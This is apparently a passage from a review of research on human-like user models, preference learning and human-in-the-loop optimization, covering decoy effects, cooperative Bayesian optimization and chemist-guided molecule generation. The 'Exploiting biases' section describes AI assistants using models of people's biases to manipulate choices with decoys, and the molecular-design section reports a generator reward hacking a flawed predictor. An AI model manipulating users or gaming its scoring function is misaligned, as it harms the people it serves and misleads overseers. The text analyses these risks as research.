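Assistants often learn preferences by showing a few options and asking for the best one. The softmax rule implies that adding an option can't change the ratio between the probabilities of the others, but people's choices often don't fit this. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, illustrate this with two sightseeing trips, to Paris and to London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70 percent of people choose Paris and 30 percent London. When the same London trip without coffee is added as a third option, the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40 percent. Nobody has a reason to choose the new trip, but it makes the better London trip more attractive. Psychologists call this a context effect.

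An assistant that relies on the softmax rule will misinterpret the choices. With β at 1, the first set of choices implies that Paris is worth ln(70/30), or 0.85, more than London. In the second set, Paris can have at most 60 percent, so the gap is at most ln(60/40), or 0.41. The estimated preference falls by more than half, even though nobody's opinion of Paris has changed.

De Peuter and colleagues adapted a cognitive model in which people have fixed preferences but perceive them imperfectly. The simulated chooser has a noisy impression of each option's overall value and also compares the options on each feature, sometimes wrongly. It combines the two kinds of information and picks the option with the highest expected value. For example, someone unsure what either trip is worth can still see that London with coffee is better than London without it, which is a reason to value London with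 coffee more highly. Computing the exact choice probabilities takes too long for practical use, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate them. An extended version also lets the weight of each feature vary with the average features of the available options.

They compared these models with the softmax rule and with a rival that learns context effects purely from data, on four existing datasets of human choices. People had chosen one of three hotels, judged which of two voting districts was more compact, picked one of six hypothetical cars, and looked for the best value among three rental properties. The table shows the total prediction error on choices held back from training (the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better).

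| Choices | Softmax rule | Rival context model | Human-like model | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The extended version predicted choices significantly better than the softmax rule and the rival on every dataset except the cars, where De Peuter and colleagues suspect they had too few sets of options to train on. The gains were small, and for hotels the typical probability the model assigned to a person's actual choice rose from 39 to 41 percent. The advantage over the rival was clearer with little data. When the assistant could choose 25 informative questions for each of 75 people in the property study, both human-like models predicted the remaining answers significantly better than the rival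 from the first question on.

The improvement looks much larger when the models are used to infer what people want, which is the purpose of predicting their choices. People in the district study had also ranked six larger sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues measured how well the goals inferred from the paired choices reproduced those rankings, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (perfect agreement). The softmax rule scored 0.16, the rival 0.29 and the human-like model 0.62.

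That score of 0.62 depended on an extra assumption. Without it, the human-like model scored −0.17, worse than the plain softmax rule. The participants probably had different ideas of compactness, and the model, which assumed a single idea, attributed their disagreement to the wrong cause. De Peuter and colleagues fixed this by assuming in advance that people compared features almost without error but had very noisy impressions of overall value. They tuned this assumption on one of the six rankings they then used for evaluation. The result still shows that a human-like model can recover goals much better, but the model needed an added assumption from researchers who knew roughly what to expect.

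Language models are often trained with the same softmax rule, using people's choices of the answer they prefer from two or more. De Peuter and colleagues suggest extending their model to these choices. It would have to include how people read and understand the answers, which takes more effort than comparing hotel prices.

### Separating goals from biases

The district study ran into a mild form of a general problem. In their paper on Occam's razor, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's skills and biases and turns the reward function into behaviour π. So p(R) = π. For any planner, they define an opposite, −p, which does with R whatever p would do with −R. It follows at once that

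(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

This is why no amount of observation can separate the art lover from the art hater in the earlier example, even if the assistant already knew what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because adding two minus signs turns a program for one description into a program for the other, so the two are about equally simple. Some absurd descriptions are even simpler, such as that the traveller wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that she wants exactly whatever she does and never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic description would be longer than these, since it has to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for wine and for chocolate.

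Çelikok and colleagues accept this result, and propose using knowledge from psychology to set the assistant's starting probabilities and to restrict which users it considers. One such restriction is computational rationality, the assumption that people do the best they can within human limits. This rules out the art hater who always picks art.

Well-chosen interactions can narrow the possibilities further. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that when a person makes yes-or-no decisions that trade off two kinds of mistake, her preferences are easier to identify if the decisions are more uncertain, even if she decides imperfectly. For example, if the traveller takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30 percent but leaves it behind at 20 percent, and she chooses well, then getting wet must be between 2.3 and 4 times as bad for her as carrying an umbrella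 for nothing. Her choices at forecasts of 0 or 100 percent would not have revealed either limit.

This answer is good enough for the art hater, since nobody expects to meet such a user. It works less well in ordinary cases, where both explanations describe a plausible person. A typist who leaves mistakes in her messages may have forgotten to check, or may not care. Shi and colleagues fitted only their typist's limits, so their method would tend to attribute the mistakes to poor memory or a clumsy finger. To find out which explanation is right, an assistant could underline the mistakes and see whether she corrects them. The traveller who refuses distant museums is a harder case, since no obvious test would show whether her reluctance is a bias, and asking her may not settle it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgments of rationality differ between cultures, and that people's accounts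 of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

The psychological assumptions can also be wrong. Assuming a narrower set of possible users makes learning easier but is more likely to leave out the actual user, which is the misspecification problem again. Behaviour alone can't fully test the assumptions, because they are used to choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well.

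### Exploiting biases

The better a user model predicts someone's mistakes, the more useful it is to anyone who profits from them. A travel agent with a commission on London could add the trip without coffee to the list and raise London's share from 30 to 40 percent without lying. Software could fit a choice model to each customer and work out which decoy would influence that person most. A shop could use a model of forgetting to predict when a customer will no longer remember last week's price.

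Nothing in the mathematics prevents this. AIAD's planner recommends whatever leads to the highest reward, given how the user will respond, and it would run just as well with the seller's profit in place of the user's reward. The user's ability to refuse is little protection, because an accurate model of her biases can be used to find bad suggestions that look good to her. Çelikok and colleagues also point out that records of earlier users can help an assistant learn about a new one faster, but that removing names from those records is not enough to keep them private.

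Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a formal test for manipulation: an AI manipulates or overrides a person's preferences when it pushes her into situations where she acts very badly by the standard of her own reward function. Applying the test requires knowing that reward function, which is difficult because her goals have to be separated from her biases. Even an assistant that works only for the traveller might add a decoy to steer her towards the trip it believes she wants. If it is wrong about her goal, the decoy makes her less likely to turn the trip down, when her refusal would have corrected the mistake.

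## Optimization and design with a person in the loop

The traveller's assistant knows where every museum is and what it costs, so it lacks only her reward function. In other problems, nobody knows how good an option is until someone tests it. A baker has to bake a loaf at each oven temperature she wants to compare, and a drug company has to make a molecule before it can measure the molecule's effects. Bayesian optimization is a way of finding a good option with few tests.

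### How the method chooses a test

The method fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses the model to choose the next test, adds the new result and starts again. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar options give similar results. For every option it gives an estimate m(x) and a standard deviation s(x), which is large where nobody has tested anything similar. A common rule then picks the option with the highest value of

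A(x) = m(x) + c s(x),

where c sets how strongly the search favours uncertain options.

Suppose tasters score each of the baker's loaves out of 100. Before any test, the model's estimate is 50 at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 20. The model's correlation between scores is 0.6 for neighbouring settings, 0.13 for settings two steps apart and 0.01 for those three steps apart. The first loaf, baked at 180 degrees, scores 70. The estimate for 200 degrees rises to 50 + 0.6 × (70 − 50) = 62, and the standard deviation there falls to 20 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 16. With c at 1, the rule selects 200 degrees next, and that loaf scores 74.

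| Oven | m and s after one loaf | A | m and s after two loaves | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | 70, 0 | 70 | 70, 0 | 70 |
| 200° | 62, 16 | **78** | 74, 0 | 74 |
| 220° | 52.6, 19.8 | 72.4 | 62.4, 14.9 | **77.3** |
| 240° | 50.2, 20 | 70.2 | 52.5, 19.8 | 72.3 |

The third loaf is baked at 220 degrees. With c at 0.2, the rule would have given 180 again for the second loaf, which would have added no information, and with c at 3 it would have gone straight from 180 to 220.

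People can take part in this search by judging the results, as the tasters do. They can also supply prior knowledge. If the baker knows that her dough burns easily, the model can start with lower estimates for hot ovens. People can also choose the tests, alone or with an AI. In *Looping in the Human*, Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2024) observe that optimizers designed around people typically assume that the user's knowledge contains no errors, and use people mainly as supervisors.

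### Sharing the choice of each test

*Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents* (Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption and splits every test between two parties. The assistant sets one coordinate, the user sees it and sets the other, and both see the result. In the bakery, the assistant might set the temperature and the baker the baking time. The paper compares this to a form of team chess in which one player names a piece and the partner moves it, so naming the right piece doesn't help if the partner moves it to the wrong square.

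Their user model covers three failings. The user knows only part of the function, may explore too much or too little (her own value of c), and may update her beliefs too slowly. After each result, her new belief is

α × (old belief) + (1 − α) × (correctly updated belief).

A baker with an α of 0.6 raises her estimate for 200 degrees from 50 to only 54.8, when the loaf baked at 180 degrees should have raised it to 62.

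The assistant infers α and c from the user's choices. To plan, it repeatedly draws a plausible user and simulates how she would complete each coordinate it could pick, much as AIAD's planner simulates responses to advice. It values a coordinate partly by what this simulated user would do with it and partly, in case the user model is wrong, by the best completions according to its own model of the function.

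Khoshvishkaie and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. Each pair had 20 tests to find the highest of three peaks, which had a value of 100. The table shows the average best value the pairs found.

| Simulated user | Assistant models the user | Assistant ignores the user | Assistant picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates almost correctly, explores little | 77.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
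| Updates slowly, explores little | 76.2 | 69.4 | 64.2 |
| Updates almost correctly, explores a lot | 79.3 | 69.5 | 62.0 |
| Updates slowly, explores a lot | 73.5 | 67.5 | 58.7 |

A single optimizer that controlled both coordinates and had both parties' knowledge reached 88.9. Results varied a lot between runs, with a spread of more than 20 points around each average for the two non-random assistants. The assistant that ignored the user did better in the first rounds because it went straight to the best area it knew, but then tended to stay on a lower peak. The insurance mattered most with the user who updated slowly and explored a lot. Without it, the score fell from 73.5 to 66.6, slightly below that of the assistant that ignored the user.

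Planning gave its largest advantage, 9.8 points, with a user whose α was 0.1. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues call this user conservative and conclude that planning helps most when users update slowly. By their own formula, however, she updates almost correctly, so the result doesn't support their conclusion.

It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from modelling the user's failings. The assistant that ignored the user also didn't plan ahead and hardly explored, and none of the four baselines planned ahead while assuming an ideal user. Giving the assistant the user's exact parameters and prior knowledge made almost no difference (an average of 76.3, against 76.6 when it had to infer them). The inference may have been good enough, or the failings may not matter much in this task. When neither party had any prior knowledge, the assistant that ignored the user scored slightly higher than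 the one that modelled the user (72.1 against 69.5).

The assistant took about a minute to choose each coordinate, too slow for a trial with real people. EU and UK grants funded the study, and its link to FCAI is co-author Kaski.

### Correcting a scoring function that a generator exploits

Drug designers have to write reward functions as part of their job. REINVENT, an open-source program, generates molecules as strings of text and uses reinforcement learning to produce ones that score highly. The chemist supplies the scoring function, finds that many of the results are useless, and adjusts the function by hand.

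*Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* (Sundin, Voronov et al., 2022) replaces the adjusting with questions. The chemist lists the properties that matter, such as weight and solubility in fat, and roughly guesses the desirable range of each. The assistant then shows one molecule at a time, and the chemist answers "good" or "not good". In the user model, the probability that the chemist answers "good" equals the molecule's score under the chemist's true ranges.

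Suppose a molecule is scored on two equally weighted properties. It scores 0.9 on the first. On the second, it scores 0.4 if the chemist's acceptable range is narrow and 0.9 if it is wide. The overall score is the geometric mean, which is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6 for the narrow range and 0.9 for the wide one. If the two ranges are equally likely at first, an answer of "good" from the chemist raises the probability of the wide range to 60 percent, and "not good" lowers it to 20 percent. With a simulated chemist and seven properties, one round of 110 answers was enough to make the generated molecules significantly more drug-like than those REINVENT produced without a scoring function.

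When the chemist can't list the relevant properties, Sundin and colleagues fit a Gaussian process directly to the chemist's ratings. They tried this on activity at DRD2, a dopamine receptor. The assistant picks molecules to show by Thompson sampling, as Peltola and colleagues' assistant did with words. An "oracle", a prediction model trained on a large public dataset, scored the results from 0 to 1, and no laboratory made any of the molecules.

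A simulated chemist that answered with the oracle's own scores brought the average score of new molecules to 0.6 in fewer than 70 questions. With heavy random errors in the answers, this took up to 190. The only real chemist, one of the co-authors, answered 100 questions in each of three runs. The average score rose from 0.18 to 0.52, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.15. In the best run it rose from 0.33 to 0.85, and in another it didn't improve, which Sundin and colleagues attributed to an unlucky set of starting molecules.

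In *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024) start from a scoring function that is already wrong. They trained a predictor of DRD2 activity on only 240 molecules from two structural families, as a project might have to do early on. REINVENT found molecules that the predictor overrated. Its best 500 averaged 0.93 on the predictor but 0.50 on the oracle. Alignment researchers call this reward hacking, in which a system finds options that score well under the written rule but are not what its designers wanted.

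Nahal and colleagues correct the predictor by interrupting the generator and showing a chemist some of its high-scoring molecules. They choose the molecules whose evaluation should most reduce the predictor's uncertainty about the most promising candidates. The chemist moves a slider to show how strongly they agree that a molecule is active. A setting of 40 percent becomes the label "inactive" with a weight of 0.6, so hesitant answers count for less. The predictor retrains on the old data and the new labels, and the generator resumes with the corrected score. The process has to be repeated because the generator then moves on to unfamiliar kinds of molecules, where the predictor's errors grow again.

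With simulated chemists who made moderate errors, the average gap between prediction and oracle fell from 0.42 to 0.19. Picking the molecules at random worked just as well in that test, so the gain came from the chemists' answers rather than from how the molecules were chosen. Nahal and colleagues then ran the loop with three real chemists, all co-authors, who each judged 150 molecules. The generator also had to produce drug-like molecules that avoid hERG, a channel that can upset the heart's rhythm when disturbed.

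| Best 500 molecules | No feedback | Chemist 1 | Chemist 2 | Chemist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted DRD2 activity | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Activity according to the oracle | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Average prediction error | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Combined score for all three goals | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

All three chemists made the predictor more accurate, but only the third clearly improved the molecules. With the first two, its error fell mainly because its predictions became less optimistic.

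In the interface, those two had to say how much they would "prioritize this molecule as a DRD2 binder". Chemist 1 took this to mean how promising the molecule was as a starting point for a drug, and favoured molecules that would be stable and easy to make. Chemist 2 also misunderstood the question. The generated molecules did become easier to make, but the software had recorded every answer as evidence about DRD2 activity, so the ambiguous wording caused misspecification. Nahal and colleagues reworded the question for chemist 3, and credit the clearer wording for the better result. But chemist 3 also had more experience in medicinal chemistry, while the first two were unfamiliar with DRD2, so with one person per condition it's impossible to tell how much the wording mattered.

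FCAI's flagship grant helped fund both Sundin and colleagues' study and Nahal and colleagues' study, which Aalto researchers carried out with the drug company AstraZeneca. Both studies treat chemists' errors as random noise and don't model biases, an approach that would not have detected two people answering a different question. Sundin and colleagues suggest using cognitive models to learn each expert's biases.

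Later projects have extended the loop, though often still with simulated experts. *E-GuARD* uses it to find compounds that interfere with laboratory tests, and *Virtual Laboratories* (2025) turns Sundin and colleagues' procedure into a reusable workflow. Other developers are changing what chemists can express. *Metis*, the interface that Nahal and colleagues used, can also build a reward from the parts of a molecule that a chemist marks as good or bad. *MolecularCanvas* (2026) lets experts set detailed structural requirements, because even simple questions about a molecule are awkward to put into words. *GEMS* (2026) goes furthest, giving chemists direct control over every step of an evolutionary search rather than influence only through a scoring function.

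### Designers led by an optimizer

How much control people have also affects how they feel about the work. *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Chan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) studied this with 40 novice designers, most of them master's students. FCAI supported the study, and Oulasvirta co-wrote the paper.

The participants designed a way of touching distant objects in virtual reality. Near the body, the virtual hand follows the real one, but beyond a certain distance it moves farther than the real one. Participants set that distance, the strength of the effect, and the timing and strength of a vibration that signals contact. They wanted people to reach targets quickly and accurately, and tested this by reaching for the targets themselves.

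Half of the participants worked alone with sliders for up to an hour. The other half tested 40 designs that a Bayesian optimizer chose, the first ten at random. They then picked three from the Pareto front, the set of designs that no other tested design beats on one goal without doing worse on the other.

| | Working alone | Led by the optimizer | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot past the target | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm | Yes |
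| Time to reach a target | 1.12 s | 1.19 s | No |
| Mental demand (weighted rating) | 14.9 | 8.4 | Yes |
| Effort (weighted rating) | 24.9 | 13.7 | Yes |
| Room for self-expression (weighted rating) | 44.9 | 23.0 | Yes |
| Time spent designing | 52 min | 78 min | Not reported |

The group with the optimizer also felt much less in charge of the design and felt less ownership of the result. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their designs and confident in them.

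The optimizer probably helped by making people explore more widely. Participants working alone tried 271 designs on average, but these covered less of the range of possibilities than the optimizer's 40. Six of them said they got stuck fine-tuning an early idea, which resembles the anchoring bias that De Peuter and Kaski gave their simulated travellers. However, the group with the optimizer spent 50% longer on the task and completed 40 formal evaluations of 36 targets each, while the others completed about 12. Chan and colleagues tested the final designs on the people who had made them, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from practice.

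In interviews, some participants in the optimizer's group described "working for the AI". One wanted a smaller gap between the vibration and the touch, but had no way to ask for it. Others were confused when a new design was worse than the last, and wondered whether the AI was broken or they had performed badly. The optimizer may instead have been exploring an uncertain region, as the baker's rule does with a large c. Two participants said the AI should take responsibility for the result because it had taken the lead.

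A year earlier, De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski (2021), in *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design*, had argued for leaving designers in charge, mainly because designers discover what they want by designing. A system that asks for the goal before optimizing fixes the goal too early, and may need hundreds of questions to learn it. In their FCAI-funded scheme, a forerunner of AIAD, the assistant also shows the consequences of each change it recommends, such as the extra cost. In 200 simulated runs of the day-trip problem, the assistant helped designers reach better designs faster. Chan and colleagues' optimizer took almost the opposite approach, dictating every test and using the person to measure the results.

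Chan and colleagues' participants clearly missed the control that De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski want to preserve, but the better designs may have depended on taking some of it away. One participant called it a waste of time to evaluate a design that he was sure wouldn't work. Skipping it would have done no harm if he was right, but if he was wrong, the optimizer would have lost the kind of test that people stuck on an early idea don't run for themselves. An assistant that only advises would have to persuade him to test the design.

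Chan and colleagues propose ways to give designers back some control. The optimizer could learn in the background from the designer's own tests and offer a suggestion when the designer spends too long in a familiar area. It could also accept partial ideas, such as "try a smaller gap", and show whether it is exploring or refining. They didn't test whether designers would then accept enough unfamiliar suggestions to keep the gain in accuracy.

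None of these experiments tests the argument about discovering goals, either. Sundin and colleagues assume that the chemist's goal stays the same, Chan and colleagues gave their participants two fixed goals, and the simulated trip planners' goals never changed. A proper test would need real designers whose goals change as they work. Researchers would also have to decide which goal to judge the result by, since the assistant's suggestions would have helped shape the later goal.
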